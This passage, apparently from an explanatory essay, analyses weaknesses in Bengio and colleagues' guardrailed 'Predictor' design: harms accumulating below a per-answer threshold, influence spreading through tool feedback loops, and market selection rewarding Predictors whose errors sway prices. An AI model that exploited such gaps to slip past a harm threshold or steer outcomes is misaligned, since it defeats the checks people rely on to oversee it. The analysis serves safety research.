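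Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.05 or more, and each answer raises them by only 0.01. If the effects simply add up, 1,000 permitted answers raise the log-odds by 10, which takes the probability of the harm from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but have not worked out how to do so. For now, they assume that even an ideal Predictor's answers would stay within the overall limit, and note that someone would have to check that assumption for each use.

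Effects can also spread through tools. A purchasing program that includes the result of each order in its next question to the Predictor can steer the grain stocks, as the clerk's weekly form did, even though the Predictor keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues allow tools that help answer the current question, provided that using them doesn't train the Predictor to influence the world.

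Selection can also return even if LawZero never trains on consequences. Suppose several companies sell equally accurate Predictors that make different small errors, and grain traders keep whichever earns them the most. A Predictor whose errors happen to push prices in its users' favour will gain customers, much as warehouse managers with large reserves gained promotions. Bengio and colleagues' rule would forbid a developer from choosing between versions on these grounds during training, but it does not apply to the traders.
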